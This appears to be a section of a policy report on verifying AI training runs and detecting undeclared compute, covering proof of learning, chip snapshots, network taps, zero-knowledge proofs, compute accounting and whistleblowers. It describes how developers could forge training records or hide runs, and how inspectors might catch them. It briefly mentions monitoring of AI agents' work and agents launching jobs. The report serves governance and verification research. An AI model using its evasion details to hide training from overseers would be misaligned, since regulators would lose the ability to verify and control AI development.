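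Repeating an entire training run would take as much computing as the run itself. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government that did this routinely would need as much computing for its audits as all developers combined. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to detect a false training record by re-running only a small part of it.

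### Proof of learning

The idea began as a way to settle who owns a model. A thief who copies a finished model gets the final weights but not the history of how training reached them. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that the trainer save the weights at regular intervals, record which data went into each step, and hash that data. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and any change to the file gives a completely different fingerprint. Someone who hands over a hash early therefore cannot swap the file later unnoticed. Cryptographers call a hash used this way a commitment.

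To check the history, a verifier loads one saved set of weights, trains on the recorded data up to the point of the next saved set, and measures the distance between the resulting weights and that next set. The verifier repeats only some segments, starting with those in which the weights changed most, because Jia and colleagues expected a forger's errors to be easiest to see there.

The researchers tried this on two image-recognition networks, each of which learned from 50,000 small pictures over 78,000 steps. They first repeated a whole run from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order, but the results did not match. For the smaller network, they were about 96 per cent as far apart as two models that had started from different weights and seen the data in a different order. When the researchers repeated single steps instead, the figure fell to 0.1 per cent. The results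 differ because chips round off as they add long lists of numbers, and the order of addition varies from one run to the next. These tiny differences build up over thousands of steps.

Every later scheme has had to work around this result. An inspector who repeats the whole run cannot expect to arrive at the developer's model, so the inspector has to check short segments, each starting from a checkpoint that the developer saved. The checkpoints need not be very close together. Jia and colleagues found that saving one per pass through the data (390 steps), as many developers already do, kept the error well below that of a whole run.

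### Shavit's scheme for inspectors

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, turned proof of learning into a proposal for governments. A regulator faces a harder problem than a court that has to decide who owns a model. The thief in an ownership dispute lacks the true history and wants to avoid the cost of training. A developer that has broken a rule has the true history to work from, and might willingly spend more than the original run cost to produce a convincing false one. A transcript is also only a collection of files, so Shavit wanted evidence from the chips that it describes something they really did. His scheme has these steps:

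1. Before training, the developer commits to the settings and the data, and draws the model's starting weights from a public random number generator, so that the inspector can reproduce them.
2. During training, firmware (the control software built into a chip) briefly pauses each chip at random moments and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The copy goes into the developer's storage. The firmware keeps a hash of it where the developer cannot change it, or sends the hash to a server that the inspector trusts. In Shavit's example, each chip does this about once every ten days.
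3. The developer keeps the full training transcript and gives the inspector hashes of it.
4. The inspector picks chips at random from a register of who owns which, confirms their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the stored hashes.
5. For each snapshot, the developer has to produce a transcript of the run it came from.
6. In a sealed computing cluster that both sides trust, the developer supplies the actual files. The inspector confirms that they match the hashes and repeats a sample of segments.
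7. If the transcript passes, the inspector can use it to check the run's compute, data and settings, and can test the final weights in the same cluster.

The scheme depends on the snapshots. Each contains millions or billions of numbers, and Shavit thinks it plausible, but does not prove, that a developer would find it very hard to construct a second legitimate training history leading to exactly those numbers.

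The larger the run, the fewer chips an inspector needs to sample. If a developer owns 100,000 H100s and spreads a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations over a year, the run would occupy at least 4,030 of them. Shavit calculates that sampling 60 chips a year would give a 90 per cent chance of finding one with an incriminating snapshot within 30 days of the run's end. A run of about 10²⁵ operations would need only 314 chips, so the inspector would have to sample 771 a year. For a run the size of GPT-3's, at 3 × 10²³ operations, the inspector would have to sample 24,300 a year. The chance of detection applies to runs that go on to twice the stated size, because a snapshot is incriminating only once the run has passed the threshold. Shavit assumes that chips work at their full theoretical speed, but real runs need more chips, which makes them easier to find.

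Nobody has built this system. Many chips already in use lack the security features it relies on, and the same chips run climate models and other work that the firmware cannot easily distinguish from training. Shavit would therefore exempt some chips at first. Developers would also have to keep transcripts of small runs, because an inspector who finds a fragment of a model cannot tell how large the run was. Shavit leaves the most important part, a reliable and affordable test of whether a transcript is genuine, to future research. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed proof of training as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without a working prototype.

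### Making a false record harder to write

By 2022, researchers had shown that the original proof-of-learning scheme would accept some false records. A successful re-run shows that a transcript fits a set of checkpoints, but it does not rule out other transcripts that would fit them equally well. Later schemes therefore add requirements that limit the developer's choices, and tests that need so little computation that an inspector can apply them to the whole record.

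Choi and colleagues take away the developer's choice of starting weights and data order. A program hashes every item in the data set and combines the hashes with a number the developer picks to produce a single seed. A public random number generator then turns the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document changes the seed and therefore the whole order. To pass off a different data set, the developer would need to find one whose prescribed order happened to fit the saved checkpoints, and no one knows an efficient way to do that.

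Their other tool uses a habit of language models, which remember best what they have just read. For any passage, an inspector can calculate:

memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on the passage

A lower loss means better prediction, so a high score means the model predicts this passage unusually well. If the transcript is accurate, the score jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the passage, then slowly declines. If the developer lists data that the model was never trained on, the score does not jump. The inspector only needs to run the model on a sample of passages, which takes much less compute than training it. Testing 1 per cent of the data takes 1.3 per cent of the original training compute, not counting any segments the inspector then decides to repeat.

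Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, 18 in all. They also examined public checkpoints of three models from the open Pythia family, the largest of which had 1 billion parameters. The jump in memorisation appeared in both GPT-2 and Pythia and was clearer in larger models, although it weakened towards the end of training. The test also distinguished segments in which they had left out 5, 50 or 95 per cent of the listed data from segments trained on all of it.

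Undeclared data was harder to find. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues added 50 per cent more data from the same source to a single segment, and in another they added 5 per cent more from a collection of program code. The memorisation test detected neither addition, because an inspector can test only passages they have been told about. Re-running the segment exposed both, and an unusually large change in the weights showed the inspector which segment to re-run. The memorisation test needs less computation and is useful for checking that the declared data is correct, but within a declared run only re-running segments helps much in checking that the declaration is complete. Choi and colleagues concede that even re-running would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments.

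Baker and colleagues list further requirements an authority could add. An inspector could insist on reproducing intermediate results as well as checkpoints, or on seeing the model improve at the expected rate with more training. If the inspector can also account for all of the developer's compute, the developer has little left to prepare a false record. Baker and colleagues do not know which combination would be enough. Researchers have tested only a few of these requirements, and nobody has yet found a dependable way to recognise code and data written to pass a partial re-run.

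The order of events favours the inspector because, as Shavit notes, the developer has to commit to a transcript without knowing which tests it will face. Inspectors can keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. A developer can expect to get away with a false record only if it is confident of passing tests it has never seen.

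### How many segments to repeat

Suppose a share f of the segments in a transcript is false and the inspector repeats k segments chosen at random. Each pick misses the false segments with probability 1 − f, so all k picks miss them with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^k

| Share of segments that is false | Chance of catching one with 300 repeats | Chance with 3,000 repeats |
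|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.001% | 0.3% | 3% |

If a fraction f of the segments in a training record is false, an inspector needs to re-run about 3/f segments, chosen at random, for a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one. This number depends on how small a false fraction the inspector wants to detect, not on the length of the run.

The compute needed to repeat a given number of segments depends on how finely the checkpoints divide the run. If the transcript of the 200-billion-parameter model from the compute calculations has 10,000 segments, repeating 300 of them takes 3 per cent of the run's compute, and repeating 3,000 takes 30 per cent. For a $50 million run, those repeats would cost $1.5 million and $15 million. Shavit expects developers to accept an overhead of 1 per cent far more readily than one of 20 per cent, so they might tolerate 300 repeats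 but would not tolerate 3,000.

Shorter segments reduce the compute needed for each repeat but require more storage. At two bytes per parameter, one checkpoint of this model takes up 400 gigabytes, and 10,000 checkpoints take up 4 petabytes. With 100,000 segments, 300 repeats would use 0.3 per cent of the run's compute, but the checkpoints would fill 40 petabytes. The actual storage needed would be several times higher, because to resume training an inspector also needs the running averages that most training programs keep for every weight. The developer would have to store all this until the inspector had finished.

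Random sampling is a good way to establish that most of a run took place as declared, but a poor way to find a short hidden stage. One post-training stage of Tülu 405B took roughly a hundred-thousandth of the model's compute. If a developer hid a stage of that size among the segments of a declared run, 300 random repeats would have a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it, yet so little training can still change what a model is able to do. An inspector would do better to repeat short fine-tuning stages in full, along with any segments where the weights changed suspiciously, and sample the rest at random.

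The formula also assumes that every false segment fails when the inspector repeats it. If only half of them do, the chance that 300 repeats will catch a record in which 1 per cent of segments are false drops from 95 to 78 per cent. False alarms matter just as much. If one honest segment in a thousand fails by accident, an honest developer has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 300 repeats.

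### Noise, storage and secrecy

How often truthfully reported segments fail depends on how the inspector allows for rounding. The inspector could set a tolerance wide enough to cover rounding differences between correct runs of the same segment, but much narrower than the distance between unrelated models. The right tolerance varies with the model, the chips and the length of the segment, so an authority would have to measure it for each kind of run before using it to accuse anyone.

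The other option is to make the chips round identically every time. Jia and colleagues had little success with this in 2021. The software's built-in setting for reproducible results cut the difference between whole runs from 96 to 57 per cent for their smaller network, did nothing for the larger one, and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report much better results from 2026. They got identical results when training a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s, and training slowed by between 1.6 and 8.2 per cent. The slowdown would be far greater on some large clusters, because when developers split each layer of a model across several chips, the available settings for identical results reduce the communication speed between those chips by 64 to 89 per cent.

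Even in a cluster with perfect rounding, chips occasionally compute a wrong number without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this happens 100 to 1,000 times in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. An inspector who demanded an exact match would therefore find discrepancies in an honest record. To tell accidental errors from deception, the authority would need statistics on what accidental errors usually look like, and nobody has collected them for the latest chips.

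The inspector also needs suitable machines. Choi and colleagues warn that re-running a segment may be impossible for the inspector if the developer uses expensive or proprietary hardware. They suggest the developer could repeat the chosen segment on its own cluster and save checkpoints closer together. The inspector would then choose one of the shorter segments between these checkpoints, and they would repeat the process until a segment was small enough for the inspector to re-run independently.

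Secrecy is probably the most sensitive obstacle, because a re-run needs the code, the data and the weights, which are the company's most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues assume that the inspector may see them. Shavit's sealed cluster avoids this disclosure, since the developer loads the files into machines with no outside connection and the inspector learns only whether the tests succeeded. But someone has to build and maintain the cluster, and Baker and colleagues list such clusters among the infrastructure that does not exist yet. The run in the compute example used 10,000 chips for 70 days, or 700,000 chip-days. Repeating 3 per cent of it would occupy a sealed cluster of 1,000 similar chips for three weeks.

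A national licensing authority may need less protection than this. Much of the research assumes two rival states, each suspecting the other of sabotaging the chips or stealing the weights. A domestic regulator can bind its inspectors to secrecy by law and fine a company that obstructs them. It could reasonably begin with re-runs on machines at the developer's site, supervised by the regulator's own staff, and save the most elaborate precautions for a treaty. It would have to trust the developer's machines more, but it could start much sooner.

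Reinforcement learning remains a problem under any of these arrangements because the model generates its own training material as it trains. The developer therefore cannot commit to the data or its order in advance, and the protocol of Choi and colleagues does not cover this kind of training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the developer commit to the random numbers that determine each of the model's attempts, so that an inspector could regenerate the attempts. They would start with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed program can grade the answers. This is only a proposal, so for now re-runs are best developed for pretraining, although much of a model's skill and behaviour comes from later stages.

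### Network taps and a sealed facility

Newer designs collect evidence from devices outside the chips, so an inspector depends less on the developer's files. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes network taps. An optical splitter copies all traffic entering or leaving a group of servers. A simple device hashes the copy and sends only the hashes to the inspector. The developer stores the traffic or keeps the means to reproduce it.

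Later, the inspector picks hashes at random, and the developer must deliver the matching traffic to a sealed facility inside its own data centre. The facility holds at least three small clusters, one trusted by the developer, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Each cluster repeats the computation separately. A result leaves the facility only if all the clusters agree, so neither side has to trust the other's chips.

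Many of the parts are on the market. Deutsche Börse, for example, used 60 commercial devices to tap and record traffic on its exchange network in Frankfurt. Optical splitters and one-way links are standard equipment, and researchers have shown that programmable chips can compute hashes at high speed. Nobody has built the complete system or tested whether it would withstand a determined attack.

The design also suits everyday use of a model better than training. When a model answers customers, a few hundred chips can work as a self-contained group, and the tap has to record only modest amounts of text going in and out. Training connects thousands of chips that exchange enormous amounts of data. For training, Cankaya would either draw the boundary around the whole cluster or tap a random sample of the internal traffic. Baker and colleagues calculate that a tap on a connection between servers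 could fill a one-terabyte disk in about ten seconds. They also say that showing from intercepted traffic that a cluster ran only the declared code is an unsolved problem.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that it had trained a model as declared while keeping the code, data and weights secret, but existing methods are far too slow. They take just under 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters processed one input, and about four minutes to prove a single step of a light form of fine-tuning. Baker and colleagues put the overhead for training at about 500,000 times the original computation.

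Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues try to avoid this burden by proving only samples of the work. Before training, the developer commits to the model's design, its data and its starting weights. The inspector then picks random items from the data, and the developer proves one complete training step on them, which ties the commitment to a working system. During training, the chips compute hashes of six intermediate results in every layer at every step, and network taps independently hash the traffic between servers.

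The inspector can then challenge any step. The developer repeats it from stored weights and proves that a random sample of its numbers follows from the committed weights and data. If the sample contains 4,605 numbers, the chance of missing an error that affects at least 1 per cent of the numbers in the step is about 10⁻²⁰, by the same formula as for segments. This probability applies only to the step that the inspector chose, so the number of steps still matters. Each proof can also update a running total of the compute used and fail if the total exceeds the developer's committed limit, which would be especially useful to a regulator with a compute threshold.

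The timings on the 7-billion-parameter model were measured, but most of the rest is a plan. The paper lists thirteen open problems. The riskiest is that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of full training, including the backward pass that adjusts the weights, for a language model with even a million parameters in the number formats that chips actually use. If this turned out to be impossible, the protocol would need to be redesigned. The design also leaves out mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, and traffic between chips in the same server, so a great deal of current frontier training would fall outside it.

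### A guarded processor beside each chip

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design by Petrie and colleagues called FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. A second processor sits with the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors all the instructions and data that pass in and out. It can count operations, hash the training data and sign a record of what the chip did. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the processor erases its secret keys and may permanently disable the chip.

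This device would give an inspector the closest view of the work, including traffic that a network tap does not capture. It is also the hardest of these designs to introduce. Open designs exist for the small security processor at its core, but nobody has built a working version of the whole device. Its designers are confident that some variant is feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security. They also think strong physical protection could take several years. Nobody has published how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through a second processor.

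| Design | Estimated time | Estimated cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network taps with a sealed facility | Weeks or months to deploy, as a goal | Under 10%, ideally under 1%, of the price of the monitored hardware, as a goal | Cankaya |
| Zero-knowledge proofs with network taps | About 36 months to a deployable proof of concept | 2–10% of the cost of training | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |
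| FlexHEG | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to spread widely (an estimate for on-chip mechanisms in general) | No published estimate | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |

Cankaya set the figures for taps as design requirements, so they are not evidence that anyone could meet them. The 36-month estimate for zero-knowledge proofs depends on coordinated progress on the open problems. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are less hopeful about special chips than the table suggests, and expect them to take six to ten years. Taps look like the best prospect for the next few years because they can be added to existing data centres, but their designers still have to show that they work for training.

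An authority that starts licensing runs before these methods are ready can still require developers to commit to their code, data and settings in advance and to keep their transcripts. Neither requirement needs new hardware, and Shavit suggested in 2023 that responsible companies begin publishing hashes of their transcripts voluntarily. Such records would not prove that the company did no other runs, but inspectors could re-examine them years later with better tests, as long as the developer had kept the checkpoints.

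## Detecting training that was never declared

A truthful training transcript covers only one run. The developer may control a hundred times as many chips as that run needed, and the transcript contains nothing about the rest. A second run could have taken place on those other chips, or on the declared chips but mislabeled, for example as serving customers or routine testing.

The inspector can instead check whether a company had enough spare computing capacity for an undeclared run. Training a large model takes thousands of chips for weeks, and each chip can do a limited amount of computation in a day. If the inspector knows how many chips a company controls and can explain what nearly all of them did, the rest may be too few for a run that needs a licence. Baker and colleagues split the task into accounting for the use of known data centres and making sure that nobody has hidden data centres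 or large scattered collections of chips. The inspector has to do both, because the run could have happened on chips the inspector didn't know about.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every scheme for slowing AI development, including approval before training runs, depends on this kind of accounting. A company can get round almost any rule by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. Amodei's proposed waiting period before a new model may assist research has the same weakness. To enforce it, auditors would have to show that no internal job on any chip was running the restricted model, and that the company was not bringing in research done by a model it nominally serves to outsiders.

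### An account of every chip-hour

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the basic method, which they call compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, a verifier checks the register, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − chip-hours whose use the verifier has confirmed

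The difficulty lies in the last term. Confirming what a chip did means checking a label that the company wrote, for millions of jobs.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could account for its compute. Dean and Larsen want to limit the share of compute that companies use to make AI more capable, so they need a trustworthy breakdown of where compute goes. Each company would keep a database of all the work on its chips. Every entry would give the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time window, and details that depend on the kind of work.

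| Kind of work | Who started it | What else the log holds |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Named owner | Code and data sets, the AI agent that launched the job, and any jobs or agents it launched in turn |
| Serving customers | Customer's key or login | Model, tokens, transcript, and whether the material feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | Access key | Model, tokens, transcript, whether the material feeds into training, and any research jobs launched |
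| Monitoring | Named owner | Model, tokens, transcript, and the work it monitors |

The log would leave out transcripts that the company has promised not to keep, so an auditor could not read those conversations to confirm that they came from real customers.

The company would next convert all chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours, and estimate how much capacity was idle. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs into "capabilities" work and everything else. Capabilities work includes anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. In the proposal's invented example, capabilities research takes 64 per cent of a company's compute and serving customers takes 19 per cent. Another 2 per cent serves customers but produces material that the company later trains on. Classifiers that screen for misuse take 4 per cent, other research takes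 4 per cent, and 7 per cent is idle.

The company would publish this breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects it had classed as non-capabilities research, weighted toward larger projects. A third-party auditor would verify the disclosure. In Lifland's account, the auditor has to confirm that the compute it can see was used as claimed and that there is no other compute it cannot see.

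Sampling suits the first of these jobs. Suppose a company filed a training run under non-capabilities research. If the run made up a quarter of that category's compute, thirty draws weighted by compute would almost certainly include it. If it made up only a hundredth, the chance would be 26 per cent. The auditor can draw further samples from the whole log, with the same odds as in re-running segments. Drawing a larger sample takes little extra work, so the harder part is recognising a false label in it. Sampling the log cannot reveal chips that the log omits.

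Dean and Larsen do not expect the basic version of their proposal to hold up when a company is under pressure to cheat. They argue that further auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even under significant adversarial pressure. This seems to mean that up to about 6 per cent of a company's compute could be doing something other than what the disclosure states. The figure is an estimate of what a future audit could achieve, not a measured detection rate. In a blog post about the proposal, they say that they published quickly because the matter is urgent and that they are not very confident in any single detail.

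### How much training would fit into the error

A company could realistically have one million chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power is equivalent to about 20 million H100s, and that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the operational supply at the end of 2025. Over 70 days, a million chips provide 70 million chip-days. The run in the earlier compute example uses 10,000 chips for 70 days, or 700,000 chip-days, which is 1 per cent of that total. An unexplained 6 per cent would be enough for six such runs.

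The company could also put the whole 6 per cent into a single model. At 40 per cent utilisation, 60,000 chips would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 70 days, enough to cross even the American threshold. Over a full year, the million chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations. An auditor using subtraction alone would have to account for more than 99.2 per cent of the company's compute to rule out one undeclared run of 10²⁶ operations in that year, and more than 99.9 per cent to rule out a run of 10²⁵.

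Dean and Larsen's task is easier than a licensing authority's. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 per cent of compute from January 2027 would delay by a year the point when AI research starts to accelerate itself explosively. If the error were 6 percentage points, a company that reported 15 per cent might be using 21, which would weaken the cap but not make it useless. A licensing authority has to find individual runs, and one that it missed could produce a model as strong as any it had approved.

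The 7 per cent of capacity reported as idle in the example disclosure would also be enough for seven of these runs, so the auditor has to check that the chips really were idle. Power meters should help, because a busy chip draws far more electricity than one that is switched off or waiting.

### Labels for a licence

A licensing authority would also need different labels. In the example, 64 per cent of compute goes to capabilities research, and an unlicensed training run could be counted in that share without being falsely labelled. The proposed log would record the code and data sets for a research job but, unlike the entries for other kinds of work, would not name the model. An authority could add two fields, the checkpoint each job started from and the checkpoint it produced. Auditors could then follow a model from job to job and add up its compute, even if the developer described some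 of the work as experiments.

This would spare the authority part of the debate among designers of these schemes over what counts as capabilities work. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still slows AI progress when companies adjust or reframe their work to avoid it, and that reasonable experts would mostly agree on how to apply. Counting everything an AI company does would meet both requirements but leave the company no compute for safety research or for customers. They compromise by accepting that some harmless work will count as capabilities work, because they think missing real capabilities work would be worse, and by ignoring activities that use little compute.

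An auditor enforcing a licence can use code and checkpoints to establish whether a job changed a model's weights and, if so, which model it changed. Deciding whether synthetic data, failed branches and other work count towards a model's compute total takes more judgement. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for counting rules that are practical and hard to game, and recommends that the rules not discourage responsible risk management. If safety tests counted towards a threshold, for instance, a developer close to it would have a reason to run fewer of them.

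Publication could replace some of the checking. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies publish the code and results of the research they count as safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that secretly used its allowance for safety research to improve its models would then pay for the work and share the benefit with every competitor. Publication suits safety research better than licensed training, because developers want to protect their training code and data.

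### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic published some figures of this kind in September 2026, along with measures of how much of its research is done by AI and how well people oversee its AI agents. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), about 6 per cent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July went to safety research. The site puts the share at about 12 per cent when only research work based on AI is counted. Anthropic describes these as conservative estimates because they leave out work that improves both safety and capability, and the compute that runs its safety classifiers. It adds that safety research often needs less compute than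 frontier training, so the share understates the effort. The 6 per cent figure is unrelated to Dean and Larsen's error estimate.

These numbers show that a frontier company can sort its compute by purpose, which any audit requires. They would not help an inspector find an undeclared run, because they cover only the compute that Anthropic counted, with no independent check that it counted everything. They also cover only one week, a tenth of a 70-day run. Anthropic calls the measures prototypes and says that independent verification and a common method for all laboratories still need to be worked out.

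The same release indicates how little of a company's activity people can review. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents' completed work flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further examination, and about 50 of those go to a human reviewer. An auditor of a compute log would also have to rely on AI for most of the reading, and would need to decide whether to trust the company's own model to do it.

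### Evidence from cloud companies, chip sales and accounts

A developer can leave training runs out of its own log, so the auditor needs a total of the compute used from someone else. Cloud companies' bills can supply one for developers that rent chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which estimates the compute used by five leading developers, notes that some of them mainly use capacity rented from other companies.

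A developer might divide a large training job into pieces that each look too small to report. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, they derive a detection method from what they consider realistic assumptions about cloud companies' capabilities. A trial with real providers would be a stronger test of the method, especially if the pieces were spread over several of them. Each provider would see only its own share, so a regulator would have to combine their records.

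For chips that a developer owns, the regulator would need a registry of who holds each chip and where. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. Better methods of distributed training also let developers train one model across many sites, while the supply chain for AI chips is narrow enough to monitor. Inspectors could start now by counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to check that none leave. Future chips might report their location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world. That would require better protection against tampering, because someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

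A registry could in principle reveal a missing batch of 10,000 chips, but it would have to be very accurate, because Epoch AI estimates that 10,000 H100s amount to one part in 2,000 of the world's AI computing power. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales had always grown at that rate, three-fifths of all the computing power ever sold would have been sold in the past year. A registry that began with new sales would therefore cover most capacity fairly soon, but it would miss the older chips, which are still numerous enough for many large runs. It would also show only who had the chips, so inspectors would need logs to see how they were used.

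Financial accounts are a coarser check. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A $50 million training run would be about 0.5% of that. An auditor comparing invoices with declared chips could notice an entire undeclared data centre, but would be very unlikely to notice one run of that size.

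### Evidence from power and traffic

Monitoring electricity and cooling has a similar limit. The 10,000 chips in the example draw about 14 megawatts, while a million chips would draw about 1,400. Ordinary changes in workload could easily hide a difference of 1 per cent. But 14 megawatts would be hard to explain at a site the company had declared empty or idle. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as supplements, less robust than their main methods.

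Finer measurements of power use might distinguish one kind of work from another, because training repeats the same cycle of calculation and communication across many chips, while demand from users rises and falls. But Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that this would be difficult if a state was trying to deceive the inspectors. They considered it more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because the inspectors could then record how each declared job uses power.

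*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) takes this approach, using the electric current a chip draws. It tests the method with a complete set of reference measurements and with an incomplete or corrupted set. This matters because inspectors may have to get the reference measurements from the company they are inspecting. The paper also examines how stable the signal is over time and how often alarms would occur. The alarm rate could determine whether the method is practical. If each of a million chips raised one false alarm a year, inspectors would face more than 2,700 a day.

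Traffic between chips gives a clearer signal, because chips that train a model together must exchange updates to its weights, which contain far more data than users' text. Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference to prevent training as well as detect it. Inspectors would confirm that chips are in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry users' text but not the data needed to train a model efficiently across groups.

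The margin is large for the 200-billion-parameter model. At 40 per cent utilisation, 128 H100s could process at most about 130,000 tokens, or roughly half a megabyte of text, a second. A connection of one megabyte a second would be enough for that. Sending one full set of weight adjustments over the same connection, at two bytes per parameter, would take more than four and a half days, because the set would be 400 gigabytes, and a training run has many thousands of steps. Methods that exchange adjustments less often or in compressed form would narrow the margin, so an authority would have to review the speed limit as those methods improved.

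A single group could still train on its own, but it would need about six years to reach 10²⁵ operations, which rules out frontier pretraining. A short post-training stage like the one for Tülu 405B, at 5 × 10²⁰ operations, would take it less than three hours. Connection limits therefore protect well against large undeclared pretraining runs but hardly at all against a small amount of further training on an existing model.

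Scher and Thiergart believe that minor changes to existing technology would be enough, with physical access to the chips but no access to code. The scheme still needs a trial in a working data centre, and it suits only chips that a company has set aside for serving users. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes checking that chips only run permitted models from checking that training stays within agreed limits. Checking training limits is probably harder, but it allows some training to continue, as a licence must. An authority could use connection limits for the serving chips and concentrate its auditors on the rest. In Dean and Larsen's example, however, the rest includes the 64 per cent of compute devoted to capabilities research.

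### A regulator's powers and a treaty inspector's

Research on detecting undeclared compute, like research on re-running training, is mostly about treaties. Scher and Thiergart list domestic regulation, where adversaries are less capable, as a subject for further work. The technology is immature for use against a state determined to conceal a violation. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

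A domestic regulator can rely less on technology because it has legal power over the people involved. It can require a company to hand over invoices, internal messages and raw scheduler logs, and it can question employees under penalty of law. It can also compel a cloud company or chip seller to produce its records, which the regulator can then compare with the developer's. A treaty inspector usually has to accept the records the other government agrees to supply, and cannot protect a foreign employee who speaks out.

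Such powers also make a written denial valuable. Dean and Larsen want companies to state that they have not misclassified capabilities work or used outside compute for it. They particularly worry about these two loopholes because a company could drift into either without an outright lie. They would first put the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move them to a channel with real liability, such as financial reports. Chief executives and boards would then have a strong reason to investigate their own companies before signing. The threat of liability would not deter executives prepared to lie, or staff who hid a project from them.

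In those cases the authority depends on someone reporting the run. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to implement, but of unclear effectiveness, because this depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. If 30 people know about an undeclared run and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 79 per cent. With ten people it is 40 per cent. These figures are probably too high, because real accomplices would not act independently and a company would choose people it trusted.

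AI may also reduce the number of people who know about an undeclared run. IT之家 reports that by August 2026 Claude was leading about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Until now, a developer hiding a large run has needed the silence of the engineers who prepared the data, scheduled the chips and repaired the failures. As agents take over these tasks, fewer people will be able to report the run, and the fields in Dean and Larsen's log that link each job to the agent that launched it would become more important.

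For now, people inside the company may be the regulator's best source. AI Futures Project thinks that interviewing and protecting potential whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company allocates its compute, if the government is willing to impose harsh penalties. It would still prefer auditors with the same access as privileged employees. Neither approach would help much with a run in another country on chips owned by a company outside the regulator's jurisdiction, which the regulator would have to detect as a treaty inspector would, but without the inspection rights a treaty can provide.

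## Checking what data went into the model

Two models that took the same amount of compute can differ greatly in what they know, because they learned from different material. An authority worried about biological weapons might care less about the size of a run than about whether the data included laboratory methods for making a virus more dangerous. If it wrote conditions on data into a licence, the developer would have to support up to four claims:

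- **Origin:** the data came from the sources the developer lists.
- **Rights:** the developer had permission, or some other legal ground, to use it.
- **Exclusions:** the developer kept certain material out.
- **Identity:** this data set is the one the model trained on.

Evidence for one claim about the training data does little to support the others. For example, a developer can have a contract for every textbook in its data set but fail to remove a chapter on nerve agents. Inspectors can test whether the declared data was actually used by repeating segments of the run, as long as the developer committed to the data before training. They must rely mostly on records to check where the data came from and whether the developer had the right to use it. Claims that material was excluded are the hardest to check, because inspectors have to show that it is absent from a collection too large for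 anyone to read.

### The paper trail

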